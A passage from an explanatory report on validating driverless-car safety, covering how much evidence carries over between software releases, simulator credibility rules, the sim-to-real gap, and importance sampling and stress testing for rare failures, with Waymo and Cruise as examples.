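Waymo's cars also drove the 271 million miles on many different versions of the software. Waymo combines the data because each version alone would have too few crashes. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it does not show that the next release is safe. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. In August 2025, after tens of millions of miles of good results, Waymo released software that made cars drive past stopped school buses.

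Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for 95% confidence under the strong prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if only 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor has no direct evidence about the new version, only a belief that it is at least as good as the old one, and more miles with the old version cannot remove the doubt about what has changed.

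That belief is hard to justify for a learned component. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions in this way is probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain how the models reach their outputs. Evidence loses much of its value even when only the conditions change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the same car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones.

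Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If the company issued a major release every two months, each would cover about 33 million miles. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 126 injury crashes, seven serious-injury crashes and less than one death. A week would probably be enough to show that a release causes fewer injuries than human drivers. Two months would be enough to show the same for serious injuries if the release had no more than two serious-injury crashes. The next release would come out long before there was enough evidence about deaths.

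All of that evidence comes after the public has been exposed to the new software. Before release, a developer can get comparable mileage only from simulation. Ten thousand simulated cars, each driving at 25 mph in real time, cover 275 million miles in 46 days. Those miles help prove a failure rate only to the extent that a real car would have done the same on a real street.

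## Showing that a simulator can be trusted

A simulator can be wrong, so before relying on one, a manufacturer carries out a *credibility assessment*, a documented check of whether the simulator is good enough for a particular claim. The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles list five properties to assess: capability (what the simulator can do and the risks of using it), accuracy (how closely it reproduces real measurements), correctness (whether its data and algorithms are sound), usability (what training its users need), and fitness for purpose (whether it suits the vehicle and its operational design domain).

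### From the claim to the range of valid results

Suppose the maker of a driverless taxi wants to use simulation to support the claim that, on dry streets in daylight at up to 30 mph, the taxi stops at least one metre short of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The wording of the claim determines which parts of the simulator have to be accurate. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, likewise said that a simulator that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing what the cameras see. The amount of assessment a simulator needs also depends on the stakes. Under the Commission's rules, a model needs a full assessment if an error in it could injure people and its results strongly influence the driving system, while a minor tool may need none.

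The Commission requires manufacturers to justify their assumptions and explain how these limit the results. The taxi's maker might assume that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², that the pedestrian keeps walking at a steady pace, and that the planning software receives her exact position. With the last assumption, the simulation cannot show how well the sensors work or whether the taxi would have detected her. The assumption can still be reasonable, and Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests.

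*Verification* checks that the program solves its own equations correctly. A car that brakes from 30 mph at a steady 6 m/s² should stop in 15.0 metres. A simulator that updates the car's position every tenth of a second, using its speed at the start of each step, gives 15.7 metres. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error shrinks from about 70 cm to 7 cm. Engineers also vary the inputs to find out which ones matter most. Making the brakes 10% weaker adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance, whereas increasing the reaction time by 10%, from 0.3 to 0.33 seconds, adds only 40 cm, so braking strength needs to be measured more carefully.

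In *calibration*, engineers adjust values they cannot measure directly, such as the grip between tyre and road, until simulated stops match recorded ones. With enough adjustable values, a simulator can match almost any set of recordings, so a match alone is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. The manufacturer needs separate recordings for the next step.

In *validation*, the manufacturer runs the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. EU approval cannot rest on simulation alone, so some track tests are needed anyway. The manufacturer compares measurements such as when the brakes come on, the speed over time and the final distance to a dummy pedestrian. It sets the permitted difference between simulator and track, and has to show that this difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. A difference of half a metre is harmless if the simulated taxi stops three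 metres short of the pedestrian, but not if it stops 1.2 metres short.

The Commission lets manufacturers validate individual models, the complete simulator, or both. Validating only the individual models is risky because a good camera model and a good brake model can still give a wrong result together if the delay between them is wrong. The approval authority may choose to carry out its own physical tests of the complete simulator.

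The manufacturer then estimates how far the remaining uncertainty in the data, the calibrated values and the structure of the models could shift the result. If the stopping point is uncertain by 1.1 metres, a simulated taxi has to stop at least 2.1 metres short to support the claim of a one-metre margin. Running more simulations reduces only the uncertainty from random variation. It does not correct an error such as simulated brakes that are 10% too strong, because all million runs contain the same error.

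Finally, the assessment sets the range of conditions in which simulator results are accepted. If the track tests covered 15 to 30 mph on dry roads, a simulated stop at 40 mph in the rain is outside that range. The Commission also expects the validation scenarios to be good enough that the simulator performs the same way in untested scenarios. No finite set of tests can guarantee this, and although it is reasonable to expect it at a speed between two tested speeds, it is doubtful for a wet road at night. Because a new tyre model may make simulated stops more accurate on dry roads but less accurate on wet ones, manufacturers must also store every simulator version that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to its version.

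### What the 2026 UN rules add

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 extend the requirement for credible simulators far beyond the EU. The United States, China and Japan all backed them, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under one of the two treaties involved, manufacturers can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks, so a lenient judgement about a simulator in one country could affect road safety in the others.

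The rules rely more on the safety case than on pass/fail tests, so the manufacturer has to argue that its simulator is credible. Under the March 2026 draft described by Sidley, authorities may respond by requiring demonstrations, audits or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal from two weeks before the vote to have manufacturers document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. This would add little in the EU, where the Commission already requires both.

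The guidance document for the rules covers frameworks for assessing simulators, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, but the UN's experts were still revising it in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues in separate talks about replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN regulations. There is still no international agreement on how closely a simulator must match reality.

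### Six parts of the reality gap

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey of 235 studies divides a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated.

| Part | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The road is dry and evenly lit | A puddle reflects low sun into the camera |
| Other people | Drivers always make room when the taxi merges | Some drivers speed up |
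| Sensors | A black coat reflects the laser pulses clearly | The coat reflects hardly any light |
| Position | The taxi knows exactly where it is | Its estimate is 30 cm off |
| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes reach full force at once | They need 0.3 seconds |
| Computing hardware and timing | A workstation responds in 20 milliseconds | The taxi's computer needs 120 when busy |

The delay in the last row matters because at 30 mph the taxi travels 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. The software in the car may also differ from the version tested in simulation, because developers often compress a neural network to fit the car's computer. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* described repeating their simulation tests after doing this.

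Researchers have studied some of these parts much more than others. For their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a scientific database in May 2026, and three reviewers narrowed 4,195 publications to 235 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 onwards. Of these, 84 dealt mainly with sensors, 51 with the scene, 21 with vehicle dynamics and 15 with the behaviour of other road users. None treated position as a main part of the gap, and only two tried to reproduce computing delays.

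About 76% of the studies proposed a way to reduce the gap, and the rest only measured it. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four families: what the sensors record, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two of these families, and three used all four. Even those 61 did not necessarily trace how a difference in sensor data affected the outcome. A more realistic image may not change how the vehicle brakes, while a small delay can turn a near miss into a collision. The survey covers only published research, so companies may know more about their own simulators than it suggests.

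### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator creates *false confidence* when a taxi passes a test in simulation but would fail it on the road, and a *false alarm* when the taxi fails in simulation but would pass on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time on defects that exist only in the simulator. False confidence is worse because it can leave a dangerous defect in a car that carries passengers.

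A single figure for agreement can hide the difference between missed failures and false ones. Suppose the manufacturer runs 1,000 scenarios both in the simulator and on the track, and the real taxi fails 20 of them. The simulator reproduces 15 of those failures and produces 40 others that do not happen on the track. The two agree in 955 cases, but the simulator has missed a quarter of the real failures. A useless simulator that passed the taxi every time would agree with the track in 980 cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the two kinds of error separately.

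Even if the simulator had reproduced all 20 failures, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence only that the simulator misses fewer than about 14% of such failures. A safer taxi makes the simulator harder to validate because there are fewer real failures for comparison.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same tests on a small model car and in a simulator built to match it. One of the two driving systems they tested was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other detected obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path around them. The easy course had obstacles on straight stretches, the hard one had them on a bend and just after it, and a third was in an unfamiliar room.

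They also ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which all the car's sensor data was simulated, and *mixed reality* tests, in which the car used its real sensors and the computer added virtual obstacles to their output. The table shows failed runs out of all runs.

| System and course | Real car | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
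| Camera, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 |

The real car and the fully simulated car never failed the same test. The real car failed seven times across two tests, both of which the simulated car passed every time. The simulated car failed five times, all in a test that the real car always passed. Mixed reality reproduced the real car's number of failures in every test. With the vehicle in the loop, the depth-sensor system did fail twice on the hard course, but one failure was at a different obstacle and the other was in a different part of the track.

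The main cause was sensing. When the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, the depth-sensor system passed the hard course every time, both in reality and in simulation. The simulator also modeled the car's motion poorly, but this mattered less. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small for left turns and only 14% too small for right turns, probably because the simulator's makers had calibrated it on right turns.

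The experiment was so small that a split as uneven as four to none would occur about 8% of the time even if the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in reality and in simulation. The camera network had learned only from real images, which may explain why it failed on simulated ones. The share of failures that carries over could be quite different for a full-size taxi. Mixed reality looks like a good way to check a simulator, but it needs a real car driving in real time, so a developer cannot run ten thousand copies of the test overnight.

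### Learned simulators and world models

In a conventional simulator, engineers build the scene and use physical formulas to calculate what the sensors would record. Learned simulators derive much of this from recordings. Some reconstruct a street in three dimensions and show it from viewpoints that the recording car never had. One way to do this is *Gaussian splatting*, which represents surfaces as many small, soft-edged blobs. Other learned simulators use recorded traffic to learn how drivers react to one another.

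A *world model* combines these abilities. It uses the recent sensor data and the taxi's next action to generate what the sensors would record a moment later, then repeats the process. According to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several sensors and lets engineers control the scene. An engineer could use such a model to turn a recording of a dry street into one where the street is flooded or a child runs out.

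But a convincing video may show something that would rarely happen. Suppose the taxi merges in front of a van. On real streets, the van's driver fails to make room 5 times in 100. The world model has learned mostly from recordings in which drivers did make room, and its simulated vans fail to make room only 5 times in 1,000. Each video could pass for a recording, but the simulated taxi meets the dangerous case a tenth as often as it should. If all collisions came from this case, the estimated collision rate would be a tenth of the real one.

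The weakness of replay also partly remains, because the further the taxi departs from what the recorded car did, the less of the model's output is based on the recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest testing new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. For example, a cyclist who disappears behind a bus should come out on the other side, and a pedestrian should be at the same distance in the camera image and the laser data.

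Images that look realistic to people are weak evidence that a simulator can be trusted, because two images that look alike to a person can produce different responses in a neural network. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* also reported that newer techniques such as Gaussian splatting still have trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

The driving software and the world model may share a blind spot if they learned from the same recordings. If the recordings contain few wheelchair users, the software may handle wheelchair users badly and the world model may rarely generate them. Test data therefore have to be separate from the training data of both.

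The Commission's procedure does not suit world models well. Engineers can check a braking formula against an exact solution, but they have no exact solution for checking a world model's prediction of what a street will look like in two seconds. Nearly all the evidence has to come from validation against real drives. The Commission also requires that a simulator with random elements be able to repeat a run exactly, which is easier to achieve because developers can store the random numbers.

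### Statistical bounds on the gap

A manufacturer can also quantify the simulator's error with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for perception errors. The manufacturer might run 99 scenarios both on the track and in simulation, and record how much the simulator overstated the taxi's final distance from the pedestrian in each. Suppose the fifth largest overstatement is 60 cm. If the next scenario comes from the same conditions, the simulator has at most a 5% chance of overstating the distance by more than that. A simulated taxi that stops two metres short then meets the one-metre requirement, while one that stops 1.4 metres short remains undecided until it is tested on the track.

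As with perception errors, the 5% is only an average. It does not apply to scenarios that engineers pick because they look especially dangerous, unless they picked the original 99 the same way.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, developed a bound that varies with the situation. They compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise. An earlier method had ignored this randomness. When they tested a controller designed with that method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, it collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs. Their new bound has the form

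|average of *F*(*x*, *u*) − *f*(*x*, *u*)| ≤ γ(*x*, *u*)

where *x* is the robot's current state (its position and direction), *u* is the command it receives, *f* is the next state according to the simple model, and *F* is the next state in the simulator. The function γ is the largest gap expected for that state and command. A controller that allows for γ can be cautious where the model is poor and move freely where it is good.

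To find γ, Sangeerth and colleagues choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one. For each sample and each command, they run the simulator *n* times and average the results. They fit a function that exceeds every observed gap by at least an allowance δ₁, because an average of *n* runs is not exact. Then they add a term for the states between the samples:

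γ = fitted function + *L*ε + δ₂

Here *L* limits how fast the quantities involved can change from one state to the next, and δ₂ is another allowance for averaging. If *V* is an upper limit on the variance of the simulator's output, the probability that the bound fails is at most

*V* / (δ₁²*n*) + 2*V* / (δ₂²*n*)

Suppose one coordinate of the robot's next position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and both allowances are 5 mm. The formula then gives 12/*n*, so 99% confidence requires 1,200 runs for each combination of state and command. With 10,000 sample states and 20 commands, the total is 240 million runs. This is feasible in a simulator because each run lasts only one time step, but it is not feasible on a real robot. Halving ε would require about eight times as many sample states for a robot with three state variables, and the increase would be far larger for a street full of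 traffic, which has many more variables.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. If the true standard deviation is 3 cm instead of 1 cm, the 1% chance of failure could be as high as 9%. The limit *L* excludes sudden jumps, but a wheel that just catches a kerb behaves very differently from one that just misses it. Sangeerth and colleagues suggest estimating *L* from data, which could miss the steepest change. The probability in their proof also applies to one state and command at a time, while a moving robot passes through many. Covering all 200,000 combinations at once by adding up their chances of failure would take 200,000 times as many runs.

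The largest assumption is that the simulator closely resembles reality. The bound covers the gap between the simple equations and the simulator, but only physical tests can measure the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

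## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A manufacturer with a credible simulator still has to choose which scenarios to simulate. A failure rate from simulation applies to the road only if those scenarios include what the taxi will encounter there, in the right proportions.

### Where scenarios come from and how to weight them

Engineers take scenarios from crash records, driving logs, expert analysis and generated variations, all of which have gaps. Crash records contain real collisions, but Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that these records lack detail on how the vehicles moved beforehand and miss some types of collision. Driving logs show how everyone moved and how often each movement occurred, but contain few dangerous moments. Experts can list combinations that nobody has recorded yet. A computer can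 turn one scenario into thousands by varying speeds, distances and lighting, but this doesn't show how often each variation occurs.

Myers and Saigol use two weights to put scenarios in proportion. One is the exposure of a whole class, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", in encounters per hour. The other is the probability of each exact version within the class, for example one in which she walks at 1.4 m/s and appears 12 metres ahead. The simulator draws versions according to that probability, and the share of runs that end in a collision estimates the risk per encounter. Multiplying by the exposure gives collisions per hour. With invented figures for three classes:

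| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Collisions per encounter | Collisions per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 20 |
| Wheelchair user in the road | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10 |

The total is 130 collisions per billion hours. The developer can run any number of tests of each class, and use most of its computing time on the pedestrian class, because weighting the results by exposure restores the correct proportions afterwards.

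Exposures measured in one place may be badly wrong for another. Waymo's cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco.

### What plain random simulation costs

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*. In *N* runs, the developer expects *Np* failures, and chance alone makes the count vary by about the square root of that number. The standard error, as a fraction of *p*, is therefore

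√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*))

which is the square root of the relative variance given in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026). For a 10% error, the developer needs about 100 failures. If the taxi hits the pedestrian once in a million encounters, that takes 10⁸ runs. As a general rule, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a probability of 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² runs.

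Real driving software is slow to simulate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Their 2,000 runs took about 26 hours on a cloud computer that cost $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take one computer 150 years and cost about $1.6 million, just to test one version of the software in one class of scenario.

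Showing only that the rate is below a limit takes fewer runs. By the rule of three, three million failure-free runs are enough for a limit of one in a million. But the result can easily be inconclusive. In an example from Myers and Saigol, the limit is one severe collision in ten million runs, and the developer simulates ten million. A car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of having no collisions, so zero collisions would not prove that the car is safe. Two collisions would not prove that it is unsafe either.

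### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of scenario *x*, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the taxi fails in it and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) over all scenarios. If the simulator draws scenarios with a different probability *q*(*x*), multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

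*p* = sum of *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

The developer can therefore draw scenarios from *q*, give each failure the weight *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), and average over all the runs. As the number of runs grows, this average converges to the true probability of failure, provided *q* gives a nonzero probability to every scenario in which the taxi can fail.

Suppose the taxi hits the pedestrian only if she steps out at the last moment and the software also detects her late. Each happens in one encounter in 1,000, independently of the other, so they coincide once in a million. The developer makes her step out at the last moment in 25% of runs and makes detection late in 40%. The two now coincide in 10% of runs, and each of those failures has the weight

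(0.001 / 0.25) × (0.001 / 0.4) = 10⁻⁵

The estimate is 10% × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million, which is the correct value. Since every failure has the same weight, the relative error depends only on how many failures the developer sees. When a tenth of the runs fail, the relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1*N*)), which comes to 10% at 900 runs, compared with the 100 million runs that plain simulation needed.

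Now suppose the taxi's software also loses track of people who fall over in the road, and that this defect makes the taxi hit someone in one encounter in a million. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The developer does not know about this defect, and the sampler concentrates on late steps and late detection, so it produces such a fall only once in ten million runs. A fall will almost certainly not appear in 900 runs. The estimate comes out at one in a million, half the true rate, and the calculated error is still 10%, so nothing in the results would alert the developer.

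If a fall did occur in those 900 runs, its weight would be 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁷, or 10, and that one run would raise the estimate to about 1%, thousands of times too high. The method is still right on average, because rare, enormous overestimates balance the many underestimates, but that doesn't help a developer who runs it once. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem *under-coverage* and notes that the estimate can break down even as the sampler produces more failures.

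### Searching for failures

In the pedestrian example, the developer knew in advance what made the taxi fail. With a real system, someone has to find what makes it fail, and much of the research has gone into automating that search.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The program controls the random events in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or other people's manoeuvres. It earns a bonus if the system under test fails, and loses more points the further the run was from a failure. It also earns more for likely events than for unlikely ones, because almost any vehicle will crash if another one swerves into it at the last second. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close.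 They searched 100 simulated encounters and found a near-collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

Some of those near-collisions involved pilots flying in ways they rarely do. The more useful ones included encounters between three aircraft in which ACAS X gave all three the same climb rate to follow, a weakness the development team was already working on.

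Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would lead to a failure. A well-trained system fails too rarely to provide enough examples for such a predictor. One of their systems, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 runs. They therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same system, which failed much more often. For each run, they drew many starting conditions at random and simulated only the one that the predictor rated most dangerous. Finding a fall by the humanoid typically took 33 runs. The method depends on the finished system failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions, so it could miss a defect that appears only late in training.

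Until recently, researchers had tried these methods almost entirely on simple driving programs, which can crash much more often than commercial ones. In a test by Warner and colleagues, a vehicle cut in front of a truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A standard textbook driver model crashed in 40% of random runs, while a commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000. Adaptive stress testing then made the commercial planner crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on the most dangerous 30% of error patterns. It caused crashes in only 3.1% of 300 runs, or nine crashes.

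The diffusion model, which found nine crashes, may still be the more informative method. Its failures were more varied and far more likely to occur than those from adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat one improbable pattern of errors. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine crashes, and the planner was at fault in the other five. Finding each crash cost about 50 cents of computing time with the diffusion model and about 2 cents with adaptive stress testing, so both methods are cheap ways to find defects.

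Both success rates depend on how strongly the search favoured failures, so neither shows how often the truck would crash on a road. Warner and colleagues also took the position errors from a sensor specification rather than from measurements on a real truck. They used the largest errors the specification would allow, with a standard deviation of two metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

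A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate of the rate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to it. Uesato and colleagues measured the difference by using the same predictor for both tasks. For the estimates, they drew starting conditions with a probability proportional to

*P*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the predicted chance of failure, and weighted the results accordingly. The square root gives the smallest variance if the predictions are right. It also spreads the runs more widely: if one situation is 100 times as dangerous as another that is equally common, it gets only ten times as many runs.

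The table compares the results of Uesato and colleagues with those of a later, more ambitious method. Their figures for finding a failure are medians over five trained systems.

| System and task | Plain simulation | Directed simulation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car, find one crash | 1,000 runs | 5 | 198 |
| Simulated racing car, estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
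| Humanoid, find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid, estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |
| Highway driving, estimate the crash rate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |

The last row comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the cars around the automated car to make a dangerous move at selected moments and otherwise to drive as people do in recorded traffic. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because nearly every moment of a drive is uneventful, so the few that a network could learn from had too little influence on training. They deleted the uneventful moments, 99.8% of the total, and trained on the rest. In simulated drives of 400 metres, the crash rate rose from about one in six million to one in 300, and the weights converted it back to the rate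 for ordinary driving.

The researchers also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. Estimating the crash rate with a 30% margin took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. That would make it possible to estimate a low crash rate with a physical car. But the result covers only dangers from other vehicles' movements, not dangers such as bad weather.

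One experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that under-coverage is a practical problem. When the network learned from scenarios it had generated, it caused more and more crashes during training, yet its estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by keeping the sampling rule fixed during training. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. A developer who needs importance sampling because plain simulation would take too much computation cannot make that comparison.

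Another approach, *subset simulation*, divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The simulator first finds runs in which the taxi passes within three metres of the pedestrian, then varies those to find runs within two metres, and so on until the taxi hits her. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million, but the developer never has to observe anything rarer than one in ten. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this method with importance sampling for systems that have several separate kinds of failure. Subset simulation needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, so it suits late braking better than a network that either detects a person or does not.

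Recent work has also tried to put a guarantee on the estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw some of the runs from the normal distribution of scenarios, which limits how large a weight can get. If nine runs in ten come from the special sampler and one from normal traffic, no weight can exceed 10. They then prove that, except with probability β, the true failure rate is no higher than

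*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*N* − 1))

where *Z* is the weighted average from *N* runs, *V* is the variance of the weighted results and *W* is the largest possible weight. This bound holds even if the sampler has missed a whole kind of failure, and its size shows how little 900 runs can rule out. With *W* = 10 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 9.6%. The developer who estimated a failure rate of one in a million could thus guarantee only that it is below about one in ten.

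To guarantee a failure rate below one in a million, the formula requires at least 8.6 million runs, however good the sampler is, while plain simulation would need three million failure-free runs. The method does better when failures are common. In a test with a simulated drone that broke its height limits in 1.37% of flights, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain simulation. So far, the large speed-ups apply to estimates whose accuracy depends on the sampler having found every important kind of failure. The guarantee holds without this condition but provides no speed-up at very low rates.

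### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Waymo's main published scenario test compares its taxi with a model of an attentive human driver, rather than estimating a failure rate. It covers sudden conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo used the test before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

The engineers first combined types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout systematically, and dropped combinations that lay outside the operational design domain or could not lead to a conflict. They checked the list against national crash databases and recordings of human crashes and near misses. Then they added scenarios based on what Waymo's own cars had recorded in the new cities. For example, after seeing double-parked delivery lorries in the recordings, they created a scenario in which a pedestrian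 jumps out of the back of one. For most scenarios, staff acted out the conflict on a test track while a car's sensors recorded it. Engineers then altered the recording, for instance by changing another vehicle's speed, so that the simulated taxi had to take evasive action. If a scenario was too dangerous or impractical to stage, they built it entirely in software.

The model represents a sober driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Its response time is based on data from real drivers who were looking at the road, and is shorter when the danger develops quickly. Waymo then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, although a human would have to choose without knowing the result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury when it was responding to someone else's mistake. The model is a demanding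 standard in that no human driver pays attention all the time, but Waymo sets the response time itself, using a stricter one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and other party, so that good results with cars can't offset bad results with cyclists. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users as a whole, the taxi must have no more collisions than the model and no more events that carry a substantial risk of serious injury. A predicted risk counts as substantial at 1.5% or more for a child pedestrian and 10% or more for an adult pedestrian.

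The test for the two cities had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo reports that the software met the rule for both collisions and serious injuries, but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed.

Waymo also checked the scenario library for gaps before driverless service began. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over and the taxi was responding to another road user. The library had no counterpart for 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway unexpectedly. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but a library that lacked so many of the conflicts met in test driving probably still lacks some of the rarer ones.

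The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and Waymo states that the test is not meant to produce a crash rate. Waymo also sees no need for many scenarios in which the model would easily avoid a crash or could not avoid one, because they do not help to separate good performance from bad. A pass therefore does not imply fewer crashes. Suppose that in one group the taxi crashes in two scenarios that each occur once in 10,000 hours, and the model crashes in five that each occur once in a million hours. The taxi passes because it crashes in fewer scenarios, but it would crash 40 times as often as the model.

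For its collision avoidance test, Waymo prefers a fixed library to an automatic search for new failures because the library allows a fair comparison between releases. It looks for unknown failures by other means, including simulated drives based on its logs. The test leaves out sensor failures, any further collision that follows the taxi's evasive manoeuvre, and conflicts that the taxi itself starts, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The other methods would also have to catch those conflicts.

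### Wrong frequencies and missing scenarios

Every weight in importance sampling contains the real probability *P*(*x*), which someone has to supply. In the pedestrian example, the developer assumed that stepping out late and being detected late were independent. But people may be more likely to misjudge a gap at dusk, when cameras also have more trouble seeing them. If one in 100 pedestrians who step out late are also detected late, instead of one in 1,000, the true collision rate is one in 100,000 encounters. The developer's estimate is a tenth of that, and adding more runs won't correct it.

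A scenario that the simulator cannot produce contributes nothing to the estimated failure rate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often the right response to a minor collision, but here it made her injuries worse.

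Many collision tests end at the first impact, so they cannot reveal this failure. Even if a sampler varied the pedestrian's speed and position a billion times, every run would stop before the taxi started to move again. To include the failure, someone would have had to think of continuing the simulation after a collision, with a person under the car and sensors that could no longer detect her.

Engineers can add such a scenario once it has happened, but they still have to guess how often it occurs. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that drives 70 million miles a year would therefore have between seven such crashes a year and one about every 17 months.

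## Correcting simulated results with real trials

Researchers who work on general-purpose robots use a few dozen real trials to estimate how far off a simulator's results are and to correct them. These robots follow instructions such as "put the brown bar into the lunch bag". The *policy*, the learned component that turns camera images and instructions into movements, has to cope with thousands of objects and settings. Laboratories can test only a small part of that range on a real arm, because someone has to put everything back after each trial. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work.

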